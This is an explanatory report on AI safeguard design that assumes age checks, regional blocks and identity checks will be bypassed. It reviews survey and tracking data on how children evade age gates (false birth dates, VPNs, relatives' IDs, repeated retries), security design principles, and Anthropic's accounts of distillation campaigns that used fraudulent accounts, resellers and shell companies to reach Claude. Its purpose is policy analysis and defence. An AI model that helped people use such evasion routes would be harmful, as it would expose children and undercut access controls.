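# Designing AI safeguards on the assumption that access gates will be bypassed

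## What are access gates, and what does it mean to assume they will fail?

An access gate is a check that determines who may use a service, model or feature before any request gets an answer. AI companies use gates to keep out children, people in particular countries, and customers they have not vetted. Lawmakers also favor them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) put the number of chatbot safety bills in US states at nearly 100 and criticized many of them for copying age verification from social media, where Ambrose thinks it does not work. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is more hopeful. According to its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), age checks seem to deter many children from the pornography sites that run them, but almost half of the pornography sites that children visited had no check. Neither Ambrose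 nor Ofcom expects a gate to stop everyone. To assume that a gate will fail is to decide in advance which protections people keep, and which they lose, when they wrongly get through it.

A fifteen-year-old may use ChatGPT through an account that its developer, OpenAI, treats as an adult's, either because she typed a false birth date or because the account is her brother's. She then misses the protections in the version for ages 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched in August 2026, with what it described as stronger safeguards around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats (Slashdot, *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*, 2026). In November, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) described another rule that would not cover her, under which OpenAI will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when nothing points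 to violent intent. Safeguards that don't depend on her account's age label still apply. The model still declines what it declines for everybody, and OpenAI can still end a chat that is fixated on violence or refer a user to law enforcement. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

Her case shows three kinds of protection. The weapons rule for teenagers is account-conditioned because it applies only if the account is already labeled as a minor's. Ending a chat about violence is signal-triggered because the evidence comes from the conversation itself. A refusal that every user gets, regardless of the gate's result, is unconditional. One wrong label removes all the account-conditioned protections at once, possibly without OpenAI noticing.

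Signal-triggered protections can still work when a user is mislabeled, but they depend on the system reading the signal correctly, and it may misread the signal even when the label is right. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a US child-safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens, where every user should be a minor, and found that it failed in five key areas. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT For Teens is Facing New Safety Concerns* (2026), it blocked many harmful requests but sometimes missed that a teenager needed outside help. Unconditional protections need no information about the user, but they withhold the same answers from adults as from teenagers.

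### What each gate observes

No gate sees age, identity or intent directly. Each one collects a stand-in, and the service draws a conclusion from it.

| Gate | What the service observes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared age | A typed birth date or a ticked box | The user's age |
| Age inference | Behaviour on the service and account data, over time | Probably an adult, or probably a child |
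| Facial age estimation | An image of a face | An approximate age |
| Document check | An identity document and an image of the person uploading it | An exact age |
| Know-your-customer check (KYC) | Identity records of a person or firm | The customer's real identity |
| Geofencing | The network address and other location data | The user's country |
| Paid tier | A working payment method | A customer whom the company can bill and perhaps trace |
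| Restricted release | An application, an employer, a stated purpose | A good reason for access |

Ofcom does not consider a typed birth date capable of being highly effective at checking age. It lists seven methods that can be, including facial age estimation, photo-ID matching and credit card checks. It left age inference off the list because there was little evidence for it and Ofcom doubted that it worked well. Inference also cannot keep a child out on her first day, because she must use the service for a while before there is any activity to infer her age from.

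Facial age estimation is least useful close to the cut-off, since a seventeen-year-old and a nineteen-year-old can look much the same. Ofcom therefore recommends setting a "challenge age" above the cut-off and requiring a further check from anyone who looks younger than that, much as British shops ask for ID from customers who look under 25. Face scans and document checks both need liveness detection, which tests whether a live person, rather than a picture, is in front of the camera. Geofencing relies heavily on the user's network address, but a virtual private network (VPN), which many people use for privacy, changes the address the service receives. Unlike the other gates, restricted release lets the developer ask what the applicant wants the model for.

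Most of these checks happen once. Many of the services that Ofcom examined did not ask users to repeat an age check. A successful check therefore shows only that someone who passed for an adult was present at the time, and anyone who uses the account later is treated as an adult too.

### What stands behind the gate

The first protection behind the gate is the choice of training data. A model that never saw a dangerous procedure in training, and cannot work it out, cannot reveal it. Removing knowledge after training is harder. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy against severe harms, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call such removal capability suppression. They write that it has so far remained technically elusive and may impair beneficial uses too much to be practical. Developers also train the model to decline harmful requests,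 and try to make it keep declining when someone words a request to trick it. Missing knowledge and trained refusals are both model-level safeguards, meaning that they are part of the model itself.

Whoever hosts the model runs the safeguards outside it. Filters, often small classifiers that score text for probable harm, can stop a request before the model processes it or an answer before the user sees it. Account monitoring tracks use over a longer period, sometimes across many conversations, and can lead to warnings, restrictions or bans. Shah and colleagues include manual audits and readings of the model's internal activity among the ways to detect misuse. They also suggest restricting users who often set off the monitors, which would make monitoring an access gate based on conduct.

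The split between model and host matters most when the model's files leave the developer's control. If a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the filters and account monitoring stay on the developer's servers. The same happens if a thief copies the files, which is why Shah and colleagues treat the security of the model's files as a separate barrier.

Defence in depth combines model-level and system-level protections so that the failure of one does not decide the outcome. A second layer helps to the extent that it fails separately from the first, so the number of layers can overstate the protection. Suppose the host applies a strict filter only to accounts marked as belonging to minors. A fifteen-year-old who uses her adult brother's account then gets past both the age gate and the strict filter.

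### Four ways to fail

Ofcom's evidence comes from pornography, social media and dating services, not chatbots, but it is still the best available guide to how access gates fail. It also distinguishes between some failures that people tend to conflate in public debate.

Sometimes nobody applies the gate. In June 2026, 26 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK displayed their content without checking ages or blocking British visitors. Better face scanning would not fix this. The site has to be made to install a check, or a check has to be added elsewhere on the user's route to it, and Ofcom raises the question of what search engines, operating systems and app stores should do. A milder version of the problem occurs when an age-inference system has not yet estimated a user's age. Ofcom wants the service to protect every user it has not yet determined to be an adult, including those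 who say they are over 18.

A gate can also work as designed and still misclassify someone who has not tried to get around it. Ofcom asked the four social media services in the sample that relied on age inference how many users they protected as children, and compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. In some cases the services' figures were consistently lower. Part of the gap may exist because the estimates included logged-out visitors while the services generally counted accounts, but Ofcom still suspects that some services missed a significant proportion of their child users. Gates also mistake adults for children and lock them out. The remedies are better measurement, a more cautious threshold and a working appeals process, although a higher challenge age lets fewer children through only by requiring more adults to prove their age.

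Evasion requires the user to do something. Ofcom's definition covers bypassing the gate, misrepresenting one's age and using another person's credentials. In the previous year, 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds admitted to getting past a strong age check, which is probably an undercount. The remedy is to harden the gate with liveness detection, document authenticity tests, and repeat checks after suspicious behaviour. These measures do little when a parent willingly completes the check for the child.

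Displacement is a harder problem because the gate may have worked perfectly, and the user has simply left for a service without one. Ofcom concluded that age assurance for pornography works on individual sites but not yet across the whole system, and gave this migration as the reason. A stricter gate could make the problem worse. Among active users of online pornography who had chosen not to prove their age, 96% had concerns about their personal data, and a more demanding check would presumably worry them more. Safeguards inside the gated model can't protect people who no longer use it. Designing for a failed gate protects people who get in wrongly, but it helps those who have left only indirectly, because a company that trusts its other protections can use a less intrusive gate and so drive fewer users away.

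### Where the idea comes from

Soldiers had reason to think this way long before computers. Kerckhoffs's 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire* sets out six requirements for an army's cipher, one of which is that the system must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without trouble. His reason was that if many officers carry the same code book, any battle one of them fights in may give it away, so a sensible designer treats capture as routine. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* gives the modern wording, which is that the security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else should count as public knowledge.

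Saltzer and Schroeder were similarly pessimistic about computer security in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They described preventing all unauthorised use as a negative requirement, because to prove success a designer would have to show that she had anticipated every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight principles to make the flaws fewer and less serious. "Least privilege" gives each user and program only the access the job needs, which limits the damage from a mistake. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object and being sceptical of remembered results, which today would include an age check from last year.

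Their principle of fail-safe defaults is the closest to the argument over gates. A system should refuse access by default and grant it only with permission, because a faulty rule that shuts out a legitimate user is soon noticed, while one that admits an intruder may go unnoticed for a long time. Ofcom's demand that services protect everyone not yet shown to be an adult follows the same logic.

Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the "work factor", the effort needed to defeat a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. A person at a terminal would need weeks to type all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, while a computer that tries a million a second would need less than half a second. By the same reasoning, a gate can be good enough against a curious twelve-year-old but nearly worthless against an organised criminal group. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975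 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a standard part of security practice but complete mediation had not caught on.

Complete mediation returned under the name "zero trust". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts from the assumption that an attacker is already in the network, which security engineers call "assume breach". It compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible. It moves the access decision close to each resource, judges each request separately and grants the least access needed. A company that checks ages at sign-up and then relaxes its safeguards for everyone who passes is using the older approach.

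### Where a model differs from a lock

The premise and the habit of limiting damage both carry over to AI. The remedy carries over less well, because zero trust compensates for a weak perimeter by requiring more proof of identity, more often. Rose and colleagues state that their tenets do not apply to anonymous public or consumer-facing processes, since an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, though it may be able to apply some of them to registered customers. A public chatbot is such a process, and its operator would lose most of its users if it required a face scan before every message.

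Kerckhoffs' cipher also had a key that protected the message even after the enemy captured the apparatus, and the correspondents could change it. A language model's trained refusals have no equivalent. Anyone who gets through the gate can keep trying different wordings, and although the developer can measure how often the refusals fail, it cannot show that they will never fail.

The largest difference between a lock and a model is judgement. A lock only has to test whether the key fits, whereas a model has to decide from a few sentences whether to help, and many requests are dual-use, harmless or harmful depending on who makes them and why. For example, a parent whose toddler has been in the medicine cupboard and a fifteen-year-old who means to hurt herself can use identical words to ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A flat refusal does harm here, even though it resembles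 a fail-safe default, because the parent loses time and the girl may close the chat before it has pointed her to help. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on mistaken refusals coming to light, as they do when an employee who cannot open a file calls the computer department. The parent and the girl will probably just leave, so the developer may never learn that the refusal was wrong.

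## How often do children get past age checks?

The more children get past an age check, the more the safeguards behind it matter. Published rates range from about 5% to well over a third, mostly because researchers counted different things. Typing a false birth year into a form is far easier than fooling a face scan, and many children who use services meant for older people never faced a check. The best data come from Australia and Britain. They don't cover age checks on chatbots, although chatbot developers use some of the same methods.

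### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The law does not penalise children or their parents. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, reported in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) that the companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that month.

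One child can have several accounts, though, so that figure doesn't show how many children lost access. To find out, eSafety asked the same children the same questions in November and December 2025, before the ban began, and again in March and April 2026. The second round reached 1,021 parent-child pairs, according to the Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026). eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the results for 803 children aged 10 to 15, leaving out anyone who was 16 by the second round.

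The main question was whether the child currently had "your own profile or own account" on any of ten restricted platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. eSafety counted only children who had also used the platform in the previous four weeks. Their share of the whole sample fell from 52.4% before the ban to 42.1% three months into it. Use fell by less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because the law restricts accounts but still lets anyone watch YouTube without logging in.

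The share of children with an account fell because 13% of all the children had lost every account they held, while 5% had an account the second time but not the first. Another 37% had an account both times, so about seven in ten of the original account holders still had at least one. Most of the children who had lost all their accounts kept using the platforms without one.

Most of these children had circumvented very little, so the 70% is not a circumvention rate. eSafety asked the 357 who still had accounts why, and they could give more than one reason. Of these, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, 37.1% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over, 18.2% had gone through an age check that got their age wrong, and only 7.4% had used a VPN.

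The false ages are hard to classify. A child who lies about her birth year has evaded a check, but the lie still works only where the platform relies on self-declared age alone, which eSafety had told platforms months earlier was not enough. eSafety blamed the platforms for most of the accounts that children still held, and thought few children had used workarounds because few needed to. The low VPN figure is therefore weak evidence about what would happen under stricter checks. If the platforms start checking everybody, some of the children who never had to evade anything will presumably try.

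The comparison also lacked a matching group of children outside the ban, and its two rounds fell in different seasons. The children were a few months older in the second round, which would normally raise account-holding and so could hide part of the ban's effect. On the other hand, some may have been reluctant to admit to having an account because of the well-publicised law, which would make the ban seem more effective than it was. eSafety collected another round of answers in June and July 2026, but EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) was still reporting the three-month figures in late October. Legal challenges to the ban were due to be heard in November.

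### Why 39% and 5% can both be right

The highest British figure comes from *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey that the polling company BMG Research ran for the government. BMG Research questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 between 18 and 29 May 2026. The sample included 270 extra VPN users, whom the company weighted back down to their normal share of the population. When asked "Have you ever been successful in getting around age checks", 39% of the children said they had, and a further 14% had tried and failed. Success was less common among 11- and 12-year-olds (28%) than among older children (43%).

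Ofcom, by contrast, judged that circumvention "appears low". It reported a survey in which 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got past a strong age check in the previous year. The question gave card details, photo ID and face scans as examples. In the same survey, 16% said they knew how to get past such a check, so most of those who knew how did not report doing so. A separate Ofcom study found in March 2026 that 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people.

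| What the researchers asked about | Ages | Period | Yes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round any age check, even a ticked box | 11–17 | Ever | 39% | BMG Research |
| Using settings or tools that change one's apparent location to get past a check | 11–17 | Ever | 10% | BMG Research |
| Using a VPN to reach content or features for older people | 11–17 | Last six months | 5% | Ofcom |
| Getting round a check that needs a card, photo ID or face scan | 13–17 | Last 12 months | 5% | Ofcom |

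When BMG Research asked about methods, 63% of the children who had got round a check had pretended to be someone else. Of those, 45% mentioned a false date of birth, 11% a relative's identity details, 5% another person's, and 6% altered images or a disguise. The last three add up to at most 22% of the pretenders, or roughly 5% of all children. This matches Ofcom's figure partly by luck, since the ages and periods differ and the sum leaves out VPNs, but it does suggest that the two surveys are consistent. A seventeen-year-old who ticked "I am over 13" when she was ten, and has done nothing similar since, counts towards the 39% of children who have got round a check but not towards either 5% figure. Children like her seem to account for much of the gap.

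A company deciding how far to trust a strong check needs to know what share of the children who meet one get past it. Neither survey measures this directly. Only 45% of the children in the BMG Research survey had ever met a strong check, so if 5% of all children got past one, that would be about 11% of those who had met one. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from two different surveys, and because a child with a VPN may go round a check without ever seeing it. Still, the circumvention rate would presumably rise above 5% if every child had to face a strong check. Both figures are rates per child, and nobody has counted the attempts.

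Among children who had got round an age check, 60% had encountered a strong one at some point, though they did not necessarily get round that one. For example, a child may have entered a false birth date on one site and given up at a face scan on another.

All of these rates depend on children admitting to something that adults disapprove of. In the British survey, a parent usually answered first and then handed over the device, and may well have stayed in the room. Four percent of all the children said they had used location-changing tools to get past a check, even though they had not reported using a VPN earlier in the questionnaire. BMG Research suggests that a reminder about confidentiality beside the later question may have made them more candid. Some may instead have changed the region settings on a phone, which the later question's vague wording also covered. The researchers chose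 that wording to avoid teaching the trick to children who didn't know it.

Question wording affects the results of other surveys too. Research by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation whose findings Ofcom cites, found that 7% of children who had bypassed a check had used a VPN to do so, while 27% of the equivalent group in the BMG Research survey had used location-changing tools. Parents' answers are of limited use as a cross-check, since a quarter of parents knew of a successful bypass by their own child, while 39% of children reported one. Ofcom cautions that its own figures may be too low because children can be reluctant to tell a researcher that they have bypassed a check, and says it has no reliable evidence from samples large enough to establish how common circumvention is.

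### Evidence that strong checks keep children out

Tracking software records which sites a device opens, so it doesn't rely on children to admit what they visited. Ofcom used it on the phones, tablets and computers of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026. In a 28-day month, 8% of the children opened a pornography site, and half of those children opened only sites with an age check.

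Even the 8% overstates how many children saw pornography, because a visit counted even if it lasted only a second or the screen showed only a demand for proof of age. Almost two-thirds of visits ended within ten seconds, and 87% within thirty. The software could not detect what was on the page, but a string of such short visits suggests that age checks kept stopping the child. Children left sooner when the check covered the whole site than when they could first browse a page of suggestive but supposedly non-pornographic pictures.

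Five children who visited pornography sites were tracked both before and after PornHub introduced its checks in July 2025. Together they made 122 visits to PornHub before the checks and eight after. Five children are too few for a general estimate, but the drop is consistent with the traffic data. Ofcom compared 58 pornography sites and found that estimated daily visits fell sharply at those that introduced checks that July and stayed broadly level at those that never did. Adults make up much of that traffic, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to how many children the checks turned away.

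Children rate strong checks as effective. In the BMG Research survey, 86% of those who had encountered a government ID check thought it effective at keeping out people their age, and 73% of those who had encountered a face scan thought the same. More than half of those who had encountered a tick-box thought it ineffective. When BMG asked children who had already got round a check what might put them off doing it again, the most common answer was a check that was harder to beat (44%), followed by the threat of a permanent ban (40%) and a message to their parents (39%). Only 12% said nothing would. Children's answers about what would stop them don't always match what does, but here they agree with the tracking data.

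An age check may also affect children who could get past it. In the eSafety study, the share of children who agreed that most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the Australian ban to 74.0% three months later. The share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Children feel pressure to join a platform partly because they believe everyone else is on it, so keeping some children off could make the rest less eager to join. eSafety regards these changes as early signs rather than established effects.

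Dating apps provide the best evidence that children do get past age checks. According to Ofcom, 12% of British 15- to 17-year-olds who were online in December 2025 visited at least one of the three most widely used dating apps, all of which are for adults. The figure was also 12% in May, two months before the new child-safety duties took effect. Average use over the month ranged from one to four hours per visitor, depending on the app, which is too long for visits that ended at the sign-up page.

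This result rests on only 118 teenagers in December and 193 in May, so the December figure could easily be off by six percentage points either way, enough to hide a real fall. The checks also had known flaws. All four dating services that Ofcom examined used facial age estimation, but two did so without liveness detection, and several set no challenge age above 18. The services have since begun to fix both problems. The figures therefore show that a strong method may achieve little against older teenagers when it is badly configured, but not how well it would work if it were configured properly.

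The dating companies would not have seen the problem in their own records. After the initial check, they identified fewer than 0.04% of checked users as under 18. Ofcom points out that either very few children got in or the companies rarely found those who did. The second explanation seems more likely, given the hours that teenagers were spending on dating apps. A company should therefore be cautious about treating a low number of detected children as evidence that its gate works.

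Age probably explains part of the contrast between pornography and dating. Ofcom found no significant use of the top dating apps among 8- to 14-year-olds. A 17-year-old looks more like an adult than they do, has more reason to want a dating app, and may have adult friends willing to help.

### Leaving for a service with no check

Some children went to other sites when one blocked them. Of the 257 pornography sites that the tracked children visited, 121 (47%) were open to anyone, and 4% of all children in the study reached at least one of them. One 14-year-old boy visited only PornHub in the first round and 25 pornography sites in the second.

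Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% had come straight from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom ran general pornography searches on Google in May 2026 as a logged-out user, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. The figure was 54% in a similar exercise with Bing in June, but Ofcom warns against comparing the two because the methods differed. Google and Microsoft have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem, and both use more protective settings for users they infer to be children.

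Some traffic also moved to sites without age checks. Of 17 such sites, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. But total traffic to the unchecked sites in the sample stayed level while the checked sites lost many visitors, so most of those visitors did not move to the unchecked sites sampled. Some may have spread across thousands of smaller sites, some may have used VPNs that the data missed, and others may have watched less.

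American researchers found a similar pattern when states began to require age checks on pornography sites. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2023) estimated how these laws affected online searches. It compared each state with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states that matched its earlier behaviour, to estimate what would have happened without the law. According to the British and Irish Law Education Technology Association's account to Ofcom, the laws may have reduced searches for sites that complied, but they strengthened the market position of firms that did not. Searches are an indirect measure of visits, and they don't separate children from adults. Ofcom also cites two later papers that studied visits themselves, *Are you 18?* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) and *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026).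 Both found that users shifted to sites without checks.

In the BMG Research survey, 53% of children had at some time chosen a website, app or game to avoid an age check, either because it had none (37%) or because the check looked easy (34%). This figure may sound more alarming than it is, because the children who had picked a service with no check most often wanted online games (52%), messaging (38%) and shopping (32%), with adult content at 21%. BMG Research adds that some of them may have been thinking of sites that had no need for a check. Choosing a game because it doesn't ask for a date of birth is a way of avoiding an age check, but it's not obviously a problem.

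There are only faint signs that Australia's ban pushed children to other services. The share who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3% after the ban. Pinterest and BeReal, which the ban did not cover, gained young users, but so did Reddit, which was covered. eSafety can't yet tell whether the ban caused these changes. In the first three months, it found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions.

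### Which failures let in the most children

In both countries, many children got access where no age check was applied. Missing checks at least partly explain half of the retained Australian accounts, and 47% of the pornography sites that the tracked British children visited had no check. After Ofcom opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, 73% of those services either added a check or blocked British users. Among the 100 most popular sites, 64 had checks in June 2026, up from 41 in August 2025, but the number has been falling since January as sites without checks overtake those with them. Around 90% of the busiest pornography sites have checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the less visited ones.

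Misjudged ages come next in Australia, where 18.2% of children with retained accounts had passed a check in error. A commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile found a higher rate among children who had faced a scan. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that 31% of children in the survey had ever undergone a face scan, and that close to half of those claimed to have passed as over 16. The survey deserves less weight than eSafety's study, which followed the same children over time and had academic reviewers.

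EducationHQ's *Riddled with defects* reports that eSafety found some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until they got in. If a check wrongly passes a child one time in ten and each try is independent, she has a 41% chance of getting in within five tries (1 − 0.9⁵). The real figure would be lower because the same face tends to get a similar estimate each time, but extra tries can't reduce her chance of getting in.

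A lower age limit makes it harder to avoid misjudging users' ages. Britain plans to bar under-16s from social media from spring 2027, and Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) examined how companies could enforce that. It identified four methods: facial age estimation, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID (Telecompaper, *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*). Geist (2026) points out in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip* that all four need photo ID, either directly or as a fallback, because age estimation is unreliable for younger users. Many 16-year-olds have no passport or driving licence, so a strict check will shut out some who are old enough.

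Deliberate evasion of strong checks looks smaller than either of these, although it is also the failure children have most reason to hide. Daily VPN users in Britain rose from about 1.2 million before July 2025 to 2.2 million, but the data don't show ages, and Ofcom has found no evidence that children trying to dodge checks caused the increase. Parents sometimes help. In Australia, 10.9% of the children with retained accounts had a parent's help getting round the restriction, and 4% of all the children in the British survey had learned how to get round a check from a parent.

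Displacement is the hardest to measure, because a site that turns a child away doesn't record a failure when she leaves. The figure of 53% who had ever chosen a service to avoid a check is far too broad, and the figure of 4% who reached an open pornography site in a month covers only one kind of content and only children up to age 14.

### What children met after getting through

About half (51%) of the British children who had got round a check, or 20% of all children, told BMG Research that they had then come across harmful content in the previous three months. The bypass may not have caused the exposure, because harmful content is common both behind age checks and outside them, and 53% of all children had seen or interacted with content not meant for them in the same period.

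The survey also found that, among children who had got round a check and seen explicit sexual content, 35% said they had seen it only after getting round one. The equivalent figures were 29% for contact from unknown adults, 22% for violent content, 16% for self-harm content and 13% for hateful content. These groups are small, between about 140 and 330 children each, and the answers depend on memory. If their answers are accurate, a perfect gate would have prevented at most about one in six of these children from seeing self-harm content. Most children who had seen such content, whether or not they had ever got round a check, came across it while scrolling.

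## How well do identity checks and regional blocks keep people away from AI models?

Regional blocks and identity checks have to stop adults, who usually have money and sometimes an employer that wants them to get through. China is the best-documented case. The American company Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models there, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, to five Chinese companies. Clearly, a lot of use gets past these gates, but it is much harder to say what share of the excluded people get through, or how many more would use the models if the gates weren't there.

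### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their services to supported countries. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) that OpenAI excludes China, Russia and Iran, among others, and warns that it may suspend customers who use or resell its models from unsupported places. Anthropic has gone further. According to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), a new Claude customer needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, among other things.

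A Chinese company could meet all of these conditions through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives this as the reason for a rule introduced that September. Anthropic was concerned that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. The rule therefore excludes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

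In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. A request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons (Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*). Organisations must also give their registration number. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July formalised the checks for free and paid consumer accounts (Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*). By September, signs that an account was reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country could also trigger a check, and Anthropic banned accounts that failed.

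Selective identity checks spare most customers from having to show a passport, but they work only if Anthropic first notices something odd. Qian writes that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering a check. This is a single case, and she poses no apparent threat, but it shows that identity checks, the strongest gate, don't stop people whose accounts look ordinary.

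### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, allegedly for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic says such developers get access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

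The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million and gave figures for four other companies.

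| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged more than 850,000 exchanges a day over its two weeks, over three times Moonshot's daily average. Anthropic also alleges, without giving new totals for either company, that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. If the MiniMax allegation is true, it shows a weakness in the ownership rule, which works only when Anthropic can find out who the owner is.

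Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so it is not a neutral source. It says it linked each of the February campaigns to a specific company through network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. For example, it says the data on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs to check these claims.

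In an April memo, the White House similarly accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In September three US security agencies named six companies and said the campaigns had also affected OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models since at least late 2024 (NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026)). At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026)).

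The agencies say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top public model at the time, but Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving that class of model, an attempt by Zhipu.

China's commerce ministry called US allegations of AI distillation groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. Alibaba had not answered the same newspaper's request for comment in June. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who thought the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese technology (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack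 substance*). Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) included no reply from the three companies accused in February, but reported that Anthropic was itself accused of hypocrisy. Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over the books it used for training.

In July, outside researchers raised a more specific objection to American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. They pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's longer disclosure two months later may have changed some minds. But how much distillation helped Kimi K3 is a separate question from whether excluded companies got accounts. If an excluded company took millions of answers, the gate would have failed even if the company learned little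 from them.

### Resold access costs less than the official kind

Evidence that excluded people get in also comes from outside Anthropic. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a market where people in China can buy access to Claude at 70–90% below the official price. Sellers advertise publicly, and their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, most of whom have no plans to train a rival model. Her sources are public listings and discussions, and informal conversations. They are good evidence of the market's existence and prices, but they can't show how many people use it.

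The market distorts data on where AI is used. In April 2026 Singapore, which has fewer people than New York City, led the world in use of Claude per person, and Qian clearly suspects that many of those users were in China. Anthropic likewise found that most of the 5,380 accounts it attributed to one Moonshot operation appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. When a regional block relies on apparent location, recorded use in the blocked country can therefore look reassuringly low while traffic from that country is counted elsewhere.

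Despite the block, these buyers pay less for access through resellers than they would for official access. Other people bear some of the cost, because some accounts are obtained with stolen payment cards and credentials, although Qian could not establish how many. Customers also hand their conversations to a reseller they know nothing about. Qian could not verify whether resellers systematically sell those conversations, but Anthropic's later allegation against SenseTime suggests that at least some do.

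Stricter identity checks can also hurt people who have never used the model. Qian argues that these checks create demand for real people's faces and documents, often from poorer countries, and that criminals can reuse the same material to open bank accounts. She cites the precedent of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises to prove they were human. By her account, scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold on the black market for under $30.

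### Is the buyer getting the right model?

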